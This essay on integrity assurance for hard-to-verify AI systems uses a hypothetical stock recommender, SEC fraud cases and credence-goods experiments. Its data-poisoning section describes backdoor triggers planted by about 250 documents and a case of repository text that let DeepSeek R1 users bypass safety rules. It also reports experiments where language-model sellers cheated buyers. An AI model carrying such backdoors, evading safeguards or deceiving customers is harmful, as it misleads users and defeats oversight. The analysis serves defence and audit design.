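Reliability means that a system keeps performing as required. The recommender could deliver its list on time every month for ten years, even if someone's secret change had been in force for nine of them. Alignment concerns the goals a system pursues. Suppose the managers approve a model trained to stop subscribers from cancelling, and it learns to favour exciting companies over promising ones. The list no longer serves subscribers, even though every file is the approved one.

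Honesty concerns what people or AI systems tell others. A firm can be honest and still pass on tampered picks because it doesn't know about the tampering. It can also keep its files in perfect order and lie about its results.

Financial regulators also use the term "market integrity" to mean fair and orderly trading without insider dealing or price manipulation. A firm that buys each stock an hour before recommending it to thousands of subscribers harms market integrity, even if its recommender runs exactly the code that the managers approved.

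### Narrow and broad definitions

Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. The word "secret" usefully widens the definition. If the recommender's founder orders a programmer to make it favour companies he owns, the change is authorised but still secret. A definition based only on authorisation would have to limit who may approve what in order to count this as a violation. Separation of duties sets such a limit by stopping people from approving their own changes.

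They divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They consider sabotage fairly easy to detect with benchmarks and performance monitoring. This is plausible for a coding assistant, because its developers can run it on thousands of problems with known answers, but not for the stock recommender. If a saboteur reduced the recommender's success rate from 55% to 50%, a test of the outcomes with the usual error rates would take about six years to detect the drop.

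Other proposals define integrity much more broadly. In *AI Integrity*, a working paper from a Geneva organisation of the same name, Lee (2026) argues that existing approaches judge what a system produces and neglect how it reasons. Lee calls a system's ranking of values, kinds of evidence, sources and data its "Authority Stack". By Lee's definition, a system has integrity if this ranking is protected from corruption, manipulation and bias, and if others can verify it.

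Lee proposes to measure the ranking with forced choices. The tester gives a model many short scenarios in which it must choose between two values, two kinds of evidence or two sources, and checks whether its preferences stay the same when the scenario changes. In preliminary tests of ten models, Lee found consistency rates between 62% and 94%, depending on the pair of values.

A similar test could show that the stock recommender gives more weight to audited accounts than to anonymous posts for most companies, but does the opposite for a few fashionable ones. Comparing files would miss this, because the model's code and parameters could be exactly as approved. But consistent answers in test scenarios don't show how the model arrived at a particular pick, and Lee leaves open whether these profiles can predict what a model will do in new situations.

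The term "bias" is also difficult, because Lee wants a procedural standard that doesn't decide which answers are correct, yet recognising a bias often takes some knowledge of the correct answer. The only documented example among the paper's three cases of contaminated reasoning is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 generated racially diverse images of Nazi-era German soldiers. People could recognise the error because they know what those soldiers looked like, but nobody has that kind of knowledge about next year's returns.

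Kasneci and Kasneci extend the word beyond the AI system to the people and institutions around it. They distinguish five layers:

- epistemic integrity, or whether the system presents evidence and uncertainty faithfully
- control integrity, or whether limits on its permissions and actions hold under attack
- temporal integrity, or whether it stays safe over long use and after updates
- organisational integrity, or whether the institution can still audit it and intervene
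- ecosystem integrity, or whether the wider supply of information stays diverse and open to inspection

This framework covers failures that the narrow definition misses. If a reviewer approves every stock list without the time or authority to question it, the files may be intact, but organisational integrity has failed. The framework also includes what Kasneci and Kasneci call "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. For example, a subscriber whose first few picks happened to do well could easily come to rely on the system too much.

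This definition is so broad that a firm could hardly ever establish that its system has integrity. The firm can check in seconds whether the live parameters match the approved ones, but it has no such test for whether subscribers trust the picks too much. To know how much trust is right, it would need the recommender's true success rate. Kasneci and Kasneci offer their framework as a perspective, without new measurements.

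The narrow definition is more useful for outputs that are hard to verify, because someone can check whether a system meets it before any outcome is known. The other problems are just as real, but they already have names, and the controls that keep a parameter file intact do little to solve them.

### Two Sigma: unauthorised changes to live models

Two Sigma is a New York investment firm that trades on forecasts from computer models. In January 2025 it settled charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without admitting or denying the findings. According to the SEC's order, the firm kept its models' code in a protected file but stored some of their parameters in a database that many employees could change. Those employees could therefore make an approved model behave quite differently without changing its code.

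One modeller altered 14 live models in this way between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) describes a later lawsuit alleging that he told the firm these models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. A copy of a good model looks good in tests but gives the firm no new information. A trading system that treats the copy as a separate forecast may also trade too heavily on the same prediction. The SEC alleges that the changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended.

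Some funds gained more than $400 million from the changes, while others lost about $165 million. Clients as a group did better with the altered models, so anyone watching only the firm's total returns would have had no reason to investigate. Measuring the harm to a particular fund requires comparing its results with what the approved models would have earned, which is possible only if the approved parameters still exist.

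The SEC found that employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, more than two years before the modeller's changes began. The firm later introduced a ticket procedure that recorded parameter changes, but nobody reviewed them. It discovered the modeller's changes only when it began to monitor the database. Each of these failures corresponds to one of Clark and Wilson's rules.

| What happened at Two Sigma | Clark and Wilson's rule | How practice departed from it |
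|---|---|---|
| Staff could change parameters directly in the database | Only certified procedures may change protected data (E1) | The firm protected the code but not the parameters, which also determined the forecasts |
| Many employees had access | The system keeps a list of who may run which procedure on which data (E2) | Access was much wider than the job required |
| A modeller could alter models he had helped create after their approval | The list of permissions must keep duties separate (C3) | One person could design a model and change the live version alone |
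| New values went straight into live models | A procedure must validate or reject any untrusted input (C5) | No check stood between a typed number and a trade |
| Tickets recorded changes that nobody reviewed | Every procedure must log enough to reconstruct what it did (C4) | The firm had a record but no second person to act on it |
| The changes went unnoticed for 21 months | Verification procedures must confirm that protected data are valid (C1) | The firm did not monitor the database until 2023 |

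The ticket procedure shows why Clark and Wilson treat logging and separation of duties as different rules. A complete log of unauthorised changes would have helped investigators afterwards, but it could not have stopped any of them unless somebody had read it.

Two Sigma's two advisory companies paid penalties of $45 million each and repaid the $165 million to the affected clients, according to InvestmentNews. The firm told the publication that it had self-reported the problem in 2023 and had since improved its procedures and oversight.

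The case against the modeller, Jian Wu, remains unresolved. The SEC sued him on 11 September 2025, and federal prosecutors announced an indictment for wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering the same day. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, puts his inflated pay for one year at about $23 million. It also alleges that he altered parameters again to hide his earlier changes after the firm discovered them, and that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. If the test data was misleading, the original approvals also rested on unsound evidence.

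These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and no arrest, plea or trial seems to have been reported since. If the changes were unapproved, as the SEC found, Two Sigma's models lacked integrity whether or not Wu committed fraud, because a firm that doesn't notice such changes cannot know which models it is running.

### AXA Rosenberg: an approved error

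AXA Rosenberg, a Californian firm, also managed its clients' money with a quantitative model, but its trouble came from code that nobody had tampered with. In 2007 its programmers made a mistake while connecting two parts of the model. According to the SEC's order against the firm, one part supplied some figures as decimals when the other needed percentages, so the model did not give certain risks their intended weight. The SEC (2012) reported that the mistake affected more than 600 client portfolios. Comparing the live code with the approved code would have shown no difference.

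In the narrow sense, the model had integrity, because nobody had changed it without authorisation. But the code the firm had approved was wrong. Clark and Wilson's definition of integrity is wider and covers this failure. Their rule C2 requires someone to certify that each procedure works correctly, and here that certification was mistaken. A firm that checks only for unauthorised changes will preserve any mistake it approved.

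Concealment turned the mistake into a fraud case. The SEC (2011) found that Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and the creator of the model, learned of the error in June 2009, told others to keep quiet about it and had them delay fixing it. In October he told the board that the model had no significant errors. Clients had already complained about poor performance, which the firm attributed to other causes. The firm told SEC examiners about the error in late March 2010, after learning that they were coming, and told clients in April. It repaid clients' losses of $217 million and paid a $25 million penalty. Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry without admitting or denying the findings.

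The clients were in the same position as the stock recommender's subscribers. They could see that returns were disappointing but could not tell whether the cause was a programming error or bad luck, so the firm could offer them a false explanation. That explanation would not have lasted ten months if the model's output had been easy to verify.

It is simpler to call the concealment dishonest than to say that the model also lost its integrity in June 2009. The argument for a loss of integrity is that approval depends on what the approvers know, and a board that knew about the error would presumably not have let the code run unchanged. But by that reasoning, any bad news withheld from a manager would be an integrity failure. Rosenberg could keep the error hidden because he had built the model, supervised the research on it and held great authority in the firm. The SEC noted that a senior executive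 wanted the chief executive to know about the error, but Rosenberg's instructions prevailed. Separation of duties should therefore also cover error reports, so that the person who built a model does not decide who hears about its faults.

### F-Squared: a record of something that never happened

The investment firm F-Squared sold a strategy called AlphaSector, which moved money between funds that each tracked one industry. It advertised the strategy's results from April 2001 to September 2008 as the record of investments made for real clients, and described them as "not backtested". The SEC found that the algorithm had not existed during those years and that the results came from a backtest. In a December 2014 settlement, the firm admitted wrongdoing and agreed to pay $35 million.

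The backtest was also wrong because it acted on each price-based signal a week before the signal could have been calculated. The simulated portfolio could therefore buy a fund before the price rise that triggered the purchase. According to the SEC, this inflated the advertised results by about 350%. The timing error may have been a mistake, but a firm does not accidentally describe a simulation as real client money.

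In this case, a false record could satisfy the literal definition of integrity. If the managers approved the table of results and nobody altered it afterwards, it would be the approved record, unchanged. The definition leaves out authenticity, which Banerjee and Aarne include in their general description of integrity in computer security. A record must have been produced the way its owner says it was, and must not have changed since. A track record consists of recommendations made before their outcomes were known, so one computed afterwards is not authentic, even if every number in it is correct.

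This affects what kind of evidence an investor should ask for. A digital fingerprint taken in 2008 could prove that F-Squared's table had not changed since then, but the firm's clients needed proof that the signals existed in 2001.

AXA Rosenberg also misled its clients, but it did so by giving false explanations for real results. An auditor could have used its trading records to work out what the portfolios had held and earned. F-Squared had no trades from those years for an auditor to reconstruct.

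### Data poisoning: every file matches

Data poisoning can compromise a model even when the developer confirms that every file is the approved one. An attacker adds misleading examples to the training data. The developer approves the data without noticing them, runs approved code on it and gets exactly the weights that this procedure should produce. The resulting model may contain a backdoor, meaning that it behaves normally unless the input includes a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase.

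In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data to poison a model. Many researchers had assumed so, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on data that included a small number of poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

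About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, poisoned text made up roughly 0.00016% of the training data. The researchers found the same pattern when they poisoned the smaller data sets that developers use to adjust a finished model. Adding clean data therefore did not dilute the attack as people had expected.

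Banerjee and Aarne take this to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That goes beyond the experiment, since the biggest commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and the result doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model favour one company's shares believably. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones, which makes it less likely that size alone offers protection.

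They also report a case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on those repositories and afterwards let users get around its safety rules. The account comes from an article that Pliny co-wrote, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but it suggests that one person can undermine the safety rules of a widely used product this way.

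A poisoned model that recommends trades is especially hard to detect from its results. Suppose an attacker gets one stock of his choice onto every monthly list, and that stock beats the index half the time. The recommender's success rate falls from 55% to 54.5%. With the usual error rates, subscribers would need about 61,000 outcomes to detect the drop, which is more than 500 years of lists. Someone would notice much sooner if the same company appeared every month, but an attacker could rotate among several.

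Reading the training data is not much more promising. The largest models in Souly and colleagues' experiment learned from about 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents. A team that read 100,000 of them, chosen at random, would have about a 9% chance of coming across at least one of the 250 poisoned documents, and would still have to recognise it.

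Whether poisoning violates integrity depends on what the developer approved. Banerjee and Aarne count it as an attack on integrity because an outsider has secretly changed how the model behaves. If integrity means only that the files match their approved versions, poisoning doesn't violate it. Poisoning is most clearly a violation under Biba's rule, because low-integrity text from the open web has flowed into a model that people trust. The rule doesn't require proof that anyone meant harm. A promoter who fills investment forums with praise for a company may only want to impress human readers, but a model trained on those forums still learns from the praise.

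Developers can record where each document came from, filter out suspicious ones and test the finished model for odd behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne recommend all of these, along with secure infrastructure and monitoring of the model in use, but consider all of them underdeveloped. Testing can miss the odd behaviour because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance. The recommender's firm could follow Biba strictly and train its model only on exchange prices and audited accounts. That would shut out nearly all poisoned text, but the firm would have to build its recommender without a general-purpose language model or the news.

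## The argument that hard-to-verify systems need stronger integrity assurance

A computer can compare the stock recommender's live files with the approved versions in seconds, while judging its picks by their outcomes takes about six years. This gap underlies an argument that AI systems need stronger integrity assurance when their outputs are hard to verify. Integrity assurance here means the controls and evidence that give people reason to believe nobody has changed a system without authorisation. The argument has four premises:

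1. Users who can check a system's outputs find many of its failures themselves.
2. When users cannot check the outputs, a failure continues until either the outcomes or an integrity check exposes it. The expected loss is therefore roughly the probability of a failure, times the loss per day, times the number of days before anyone discovers it.
3. People who build, sell or work on the system can gain from a failure that stays hidden.
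4. Someone can check integrity now, however late the outcomes arrive.

If all four are true, integrity assurance should increase with the verification delay and with the stakes.

### Hidden failures last longer

A programmer whose AI assistant starts writing broken code after an overnight update will probably find out the same morning, when her tests fail. She can go back to the old version without knowing whether somebody tampered with the new one. A subscriber to the stock recommender has no such test, so she keeps following the bad advice. The cost depends on three quantities:

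expected loss ≈ probability of a failure × loss per day × days until discovery

Suppose subscribers together invest $10 million in each monthly list. A right pick beats the index by an average of 10 percentage points over its 12 months, and a wrong one trails it by the same amount. At a success rate of 55%, the picks beat the index by 1 point on average, which is worth $100,000 per list. If someone secretly changes a parameter and the rate drops to 50%, the loss of that gain costs subscribers $100,000 a month, or about $3,300 a day.

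With the usual error rates, detecting the drop from outcomes takes 74 months, and by then the loss has reached $7.4 million. A daily comparison with the approved parameters detects the change within a day, so at most one altered list goes out. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone makes such a change, the expected loss for each year is $370,000 without the comparison and at most $5,000 with it.

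The daily comparison is worth the difference between those two figures. It would be worth almost nothing to the programmer, because her tests expose a bad update sooner. The value of an integrity check depends on how much earlier it finds a failure than users would, so it can save more time when outputs take longer to verify.

### Fast losses: Knight Capital

A failure that everyone sees immediately can also be ruinous. Knight Capital was an American firm that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its systems sent out unintended orders for about 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. At $3,300 a day, the tampered recommender would take almost 400 years to cause a loss that large.

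When Knight Capital was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, a technician missed one of them, according to the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a marker on the new orders switched it on.

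The old function originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. The eighth server therefore kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete, and 212 customer orders resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

Senior staff saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. But the account that held it collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the trades came from. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old function there too. The last term in the formula should therefore be the time until someone stops the failure, which can be much longer than the time until someone notices it. AXA Rosenberg's coding error likewise continued for months after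 the firm's co-founder learned of it.

Knight's case counts against tying assurance to the verification delay, because the firm's outputs were easy to verify and the loss was enormous anyway. The case still supports integrity assurance, because one live server did not match the version Knight meant to run, even before trading began. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for "a simple double-check" could have found the missed server and prevented the loss. A system this fast needs the check before its code goes live and a program that can halt trading automatically, since a daily comparison may come hours too late.

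The case also weakens the premise that users find failures they can see. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, a Knight system sent staff 97 automated emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

### Limiting the stake instead

Investors can reduce the loss more cheaply by investing less on any one recommender's advice. If a subscriber invests 5% of her savings in the picks, losing the service's whole advantage of 1 percentage point a year costs her 0.05% of her savings a year. A small stake protects an investor like her better than any audit she could afford.

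Spreading money across several similar services doesn't reduce the expected loss. If subscribers divide the $10 million equally among ten services, each with a 5% chance of tampering, the expected loss is still $370,000 a year. Losing the full $7.4 million becomes much less likely, but this benefit depends on the services failing independently, and services built on the same commercial language model may all fail together.

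An insider also has reason to tamper with the list even when each subscriber's stake is small. If 100,000 subscribers each invest a little, a person who can get one stock onto the list still moves a lot of money.

### Who gains from a hidden failure

The economists Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways sellers can cheat ignorant buyers in markets for credence goods, such as car repairs. In undertreatment, the customer needs an elaborate service but gets a cheap one that doesn't solve her problem. In overtreatment, she gets an elaborate service when a cheap one would have been enough. In overcharging, she gets the cheap service but is billed for the elaborate one. A firm that advertises a recommender with expensive live data, but runs last year's model on free data, overcharges its subscribers. If its recommendations are worse as a result, it also undertreats them.

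Their model shows that prices can keep sellers honest under three conditions: customers are alike, it is too costly to get a diagnosis from one seller and treatment from another, and there is either liability or verifiability. Liability means that the seller has to provide a service that solves the problem. Verifiability means only that the customer can confirm which service she received, not whether it was the one she needed.

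Verifiability should work through the seller's profit margins. If a mechanic makes the same profit on a small repair as on a large one, he has no reason to recommend the wrong one, and customers who understand this will choose him over his rivals. With neither liability nor verifiability, every self-interested seller provides the cheap service and charges for the expensive one. Customers expect this, so the market collapses unless the price is low enough to make buying worth the risk.

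An integrity check gives the recommender's subscribers something close to verifiability in this sense. They learn that they are getting the approved model, but not whether its picks are good.

### An experiment on liability and verifiability

Dulleck and colleagues tested the theory in 2011 with 936 students, who played in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. Each buyer was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem and didn't know which. Solving it was worth 10 points to the buyer. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and solved only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and solved both kinds.

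Sellers first set a price of between 1 and 11 points for each treatment. If the buyer agreed to trade, the seller learned what the problem was, chose a treatment and decided which of the two prices to charge. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

The researchers independently varied liability, verifiability, reputation (buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before) and competition (buyers could choose among the four sellers), which made 16 versions of the market.

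Without any of these, the theory predicts no trade. A buyer who expects the cheap treatment values it at 5 points on average, because it solves her problem half the time. Since she can get 1.6 points by staying out and prices are whole numbers, she will pay at most 3. The seller would then earn 1 point after costs, less than the 1.6 from staying out. With either liability or verifiability, the theory predicts that everyone trades and every buyer gets the right treatment.

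The table gives the results. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Buyers with a major problem who got the cheap treatment | Buyer's average profit (1.6 for staying out) | Efficiency | Efficiency with competition and reputation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 53% | 1.00 | 18% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | 1.06 | 16% | 46% |
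| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 2.12 | 84% | 96% |
| Both | 82% | Impossible | 2.37 | 81% | 93% |

Liability worked almost as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability alone did not help. Sellers set prices with equal profit margins in only about 4% of cases. Their most common prices were 6 points for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, so they earned 4 points from the first and 2 from the second. Buyers could see which treatment they had received, but many still had an unsolved problem, and on average they would have done better to stay out of the market.

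When buyers had no other protection, reputation didn't reduce undertreatment either. It raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 63% and the average seller's profit from 2.69 to 3.21 points. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that buyers may become too trusting when sellers can build a reputation. Competition lowered prices by about 2 points but didn't make sellers more honest.

Verifiability looks more useful in the last column of the table, where buyers could both recognise sellers and choose among them. Efficiency there was 46% with verifiability and 14% without it. Information about what a seller delivered seems to help mainly when buyers can switch to another seller.

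### Why liability is not enough

These results challenge the argument. The experiment suggests that an integrity check providing only verifiability will do little by itself, and that buyers should ask for liability instead.

Outside the laboratory, however, liability for results requires someone to establish what the result was and who caused it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer use repairs to show why this is difficult. A badly repaired machine may work for a while before it fails, so a guarantee has to cover a long period. But over that time the machine may also break for reasons unrelated to the repair, and an owner with a full guarantee has little reason to look after it.

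Stock picks have the same problem to a much greater degree. Suppose the service had to compensate subscribers for every pick that trailed the index. In an average year, a service that was right 55% of the time would pay for 54 of its 120 picks, and one that picked at random would pay for 60, only 11% more. Even if the picks were independent, the better service would pay more by chance in about one year in five. Both would probably raise their subscription fees to cover the payments. In the experiment, too, the average price paid rose from 7.08 to 7.77 points when sellers were liable.

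A firm can more sensibly accept liability for a fact that a court can establish now, such as whether it ran the system it claimed to run. Two Sigma, for example, repaid clients for losses from its unauthorised parameter changes, and did not have to wait for enough returns to show whether the models could forecast.

Integrity assurance is more useful as a basis for liability than as information for buyers. A regulator or court can act on evidence that the parameters didn't match the version the firm approved, while subscribers can do little with a report that they did. This liability doesn't protect anyone from a bad model that the firm properly approved.

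### Later evidence, including AI sellers

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) reviews field studies that found sellers exploiting their customers' ignorance in repairs, medicine, taxi rides and financial advice. One of these studies, *Credence Goods Markets and the Informational Value of New Media*, is a natural field experiment, in which the sellers don't know that researchers are studying them. Erlei reports that customers in that experiment got better outcomes when online ratings were available, but not when they could diagnose the problem themselves.

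This finding is more encouraging than the laboratory result on reputation, but it may not apply to stock picks. Repair customers can at least report that the machine works and what they paid, whereas a subscriber's rating of a recommender after a good month mostly reflects luck.

Erlei also ran the 2011 market with language models as sellers, in a one-round version with competing sellers. Again, liability improved human markets and verifiability did not. When language models played both roles without liability, no trade succeeded, because the sellers priced aggressively and the buyers distrusted them. The seller models consistently intended to cheat unless their instructions gave them some concern for the buyer.

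In another version, human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective, such as maximising their own profit or the total gains of both sides. When buyers could see the objectives, they moved to sellers who had chosen ones that took buyers' interests into account. Efficiency rose sharply even without liability or verifiability, but this improvement disappeared when the objectives were hidden.

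This supports integrity assurance better than anything in the 2011 experiment, because buyers benefited from knowing how the system would make its decisions. But they could rely on the disclosure because the experimenter controlled it. A real firm could publish one objective and use another, and Erlei notes that regulation may be necessary to make such disclosures more than "cheap talk". Buyers would need evidence that the firm's system uses the published objective.

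Giving subscribers their own AI assistant is unlikely to solve the problem. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both buyers and sellers, in 50 single-round markets and 15 longer ones for each set of conditions. Over 16 rounds, most buyers learned to trade, but only because prices fell. They ignored what the profit margins implied about the seller's incentives, and sellers not instructed to care about buyers kept cheating. Using stronger models may improve the buyers' decisions, but it would also make the sellers more capable.

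In all these experiments, the sellers know what the buyer needs. The firm behind the stock recommender may not know this, in which case it can't hold back better picks. It can still profit by saving money on data, hiding an error or claiming a track record it doesn't have. An employee can also profit by tampering with the system, and has more reason to try if the change is likely to stay hidden for six years than if someone will find it the next day. A daily comparison may therefore reduce the probability of tampering as well as its duration.

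### The comparison with human advisers

A critic could argue that it is unfair to insist on checking software against an approved copy each morning if a human stockbroker's clients can manage without such a check. A stockbroker who was right 55% of the time would take just as long to judge as the recommender and could have the same reasons to hide a failure, but nobody checks her judgement this way.

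Some evidence supports trusting people more. In the 2011 experiment, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in every round even though no rule required it. Erlei found that markets with human sellers were generally more efficient than those with AI sellers, partly because human sellers cared more about their buyers. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's review of the research since 2006 also lists concern for others among the influences on sellers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest that a doctor's oath or conscience can partly replace formal liability, but they don't expect this to work for institutions that seek profit, and a firm that sells an AI recommender is one.

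The practical differences between human brokers and AI systems are more important. A dishonest broker misleads her own clients, while one altered parameter in an AI system changes the advice to every subscriber at once. Software is also much easier to check, because a computer can compare two parameter files exactly and with almost no effort, whereas nobody can compare a broker's mind with last month's version. It is reasonable to require such a check where one exists, even if there is no equivalent for people.

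The objection does show that the argument also applies to human advisers. If a broker secretly takes payments to recommend a company, this is as hard to detect from her results as a tampered parameter is from an AI system's results. The same reasoning would support keeping independent records of her recommendations and requiring approval from someone who does not share her commission.

### What a check today can and cannot establish

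Integrity assurance cannot expose a mistake that the firm approved, like AXA Rosenberg's, but without it the evidence about accuracy is unreliable too.

Suppose someone lowers the recommender's success rate from 55% to 50% halfway through the six-year test of 617 picks. The approved system would have passed the test about 80% of the time, but the mixed record passes only about 36% of the time. A subscriber who sees it fail will conclude that the approved system was probably worthless. But she has tested two different systems and learned little about either. If the files are intact, she can attribute the record to the system she is paying for.

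Integrity assurance also costs money, and the expected-loss formula gives a rough limit on how much to spend. In the example, preventing the tampering is worth at most $370,000 a year. An automatic comparison costs far less than that, and a second employee who reviews every change may also be worth paying for, but a $1 million annual audit is not. If subscribers invested only $100,000 a month in total, the limit would be $3,700 a year. The estimate depends on the assumed 5% chance of tampering, the input a firm is least likely to know.

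The harm from false confidence is harder to measure. In March 2012, less than five months before Knight's loss, its chief executive signed the annual certification that an SEC rule required. He relied on a report in which eight senior employees had signed their own certifications. According to the SEC, they all believed that Knight complied with the rule. His certification stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and he did not notice the error.

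Knight's initial review had mostly listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the software that sent the orders malfunctioned. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after the market opened. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the case (SEC, 2013).

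An accurate integrity certificate can still do harm. If subscribers invested twice as much in the picks because a certificate showed that the files were unaltered, they would lose twice as much from any mistake in the version the firm had approved. A useful assurance therefore describes a specific test that the system could have failed, such as whether this morning's parameters matched the approved ones on every server. It also needs a person with the authority to stop the system when the test fails.

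### The form of the argument that survives

The argument holds if the level of assurance depends on the loss it can prevent, and verification delay is treated as one of several factors that affect that loss. A long delay justifies more frequent and more independent checks when people invest a lot of money based on the advice and someone could profit from a hidden change. A system that can lose a fortune in minutes needs equally strict checks before each release, even though its failures are obvious. For a small newsletter whose readers invest little, an automatic comparison and a second person to approve changes may be enough.

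According to the evidence from credence goods, someone outside the firm must also be able to act on the results of the checks, by penalising the firm or taking their business elsewhere.

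## Audit trails: what to record and how to make the record trustworthy

Regulators and subscribers can act against a firm for running an unapproved system only if they can find out which system it ran. They need an audit trail, a record that lets an outsider reconstruct what the system did, which version and inputs it used, and who approved it. But the stock recommender's firm writes this record itself and may want to alter it afterwards to look better.

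A good audit trail has four properties, and a record can have any one of them without the others:

- reconstructability, or whether the record has enough detail to show how a list came about
- completeness, or whether every recommendation is in it, including the bad ones
- tamper evidence, or whether an outsider can detect later changes (though nothing prevents them)
- proof of time, or whether an outsider can establish when a record existed

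F-Squared's advertised record, for example, lacked proof of time. A bare list of dates and stock names could have the last three properties, but nobody could tell from it which model chose the stocks.

### What to record for one pick

The table shows an invented record for one of the recommender's picks. Entries ending in dots are shortened hashes, which are digital fingerprints of files.

| Field | Entry | What an outsider can check with it |
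|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 427 (pick 7 on the 43rd list) | Whether records are missing |
| Input snapshot | Folder of prices, accounts and headlines, 5e1a… | What the model had to work with |
| Source times | Last price 30 September 2025, 16:00; last headline published 18:42 | Whether later information leaked in |
| Model and parameters | Weights b07f…; settings 22d8… (at most three picks per industry) | Whether this was the approved version |
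| Software and hardware | Program version, compiler version, type of graphics card | Whether a replay uses the same setup |
| Prompt and retrieved documents | Prompt 90c4…; 14 articles, each with its own hash | Whether an article contained hidden instructions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, seed 8812 | Whether chance affected the answer |
| Output | Buy Aldmoor Instruments; 57% confidence that it beats the index over 12 months; written rationale | What the firm actually predicted |
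| Reviewer's action | Approved unchanged, 1 October 2025, 08:52, after four minutes | Whether a person intervened |
| Approval reference | Change ticket 118, approved by two people who did not write the change | Who allowed this version to run |
| Outcome (added 1 October 2026) | Stock +3.1%, index +8.4%: wrong | Whether the prediction came true |

Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a language model's choice of words, and the seed is the number that starts the random choices. Each recommendation needs a stated time horizon because otherwise the firm could wait for a flattering date to judge it. A stated confidence lets someone check later whether the recommendations succeeded as often as predicted, as they could with a weather forecaster's chances of rain.

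The firm has to record the minute each source item became public, because matching headlines by date alone made Wang's headline-trading rule look profitable. It also has to keep its own copy of every article, since a web page may change or disappear before anyone asks about it.

The firm should add the outcome as a new entry and leave the original unchanged. It should also add new entries for corrections and for any stock the reviewer removed from the list. If it doesn't record the removals, the reviewer's judgement will look like the model's. If another company hosts the model, the firm cannot hash the weights and can record only the version name the host reports.

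### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The function is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. The function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a number that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. If someone changes a single digit in a record, anyone with the record's old hash can detect the change.

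A hash stored next to its record is little help, because whoever changes the record can replace the hash too. A hash chain makes this harder:

1. The firm puts the hash of record 426 into record 427.
2. It hashes record 427, including that number, and puts the result into record 428.
3. It continues in the same way, so each hash depends on every earlier record.

If the firm later changes record 427 from a loss to a gain, the record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 428. The firm can hide the change by rewriting every later record, which takes a computer well under a second. The hash chain therefore protects the records only if someone outside the firm holds a recent hash. A subscriber who saved the hash of record 430 can detect a change to any of the first 430 records.

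Long chains are also slow to check, because an auditor has to go through every link between the record and the latest hash. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that checking one event in a log of 80 million can take 800 megabytes of data. The paper's design, which arranges the hashes in a tree, needs 3 kilobytes.

### Merkle trees

Such a structure is called a Merkle tree. Suppose the service has made 1,024 recommendations, which would take it about eight and a half years. The firm builds the tree in three steps:

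1. It hashes each of the 1,024 records.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512.
3. It repeats this until one hash, the root, remains after ten rounds.

To prove that record 5 is in the log, the firm gives the auditor the record and ten hashes. The auditor hashes record 5 and combines the result with the hash of record 6. She combines that with the hash for records 7 and 8, then with the hash for records 1 to 4, then 9 to 16, and so on up to the hash for records 513 to 1,024. If the final hash matches the root she already holds, record 5 is in the log and unchanged. The ten hashes take up 320 bytes, and doubling the log adds only one more hash.

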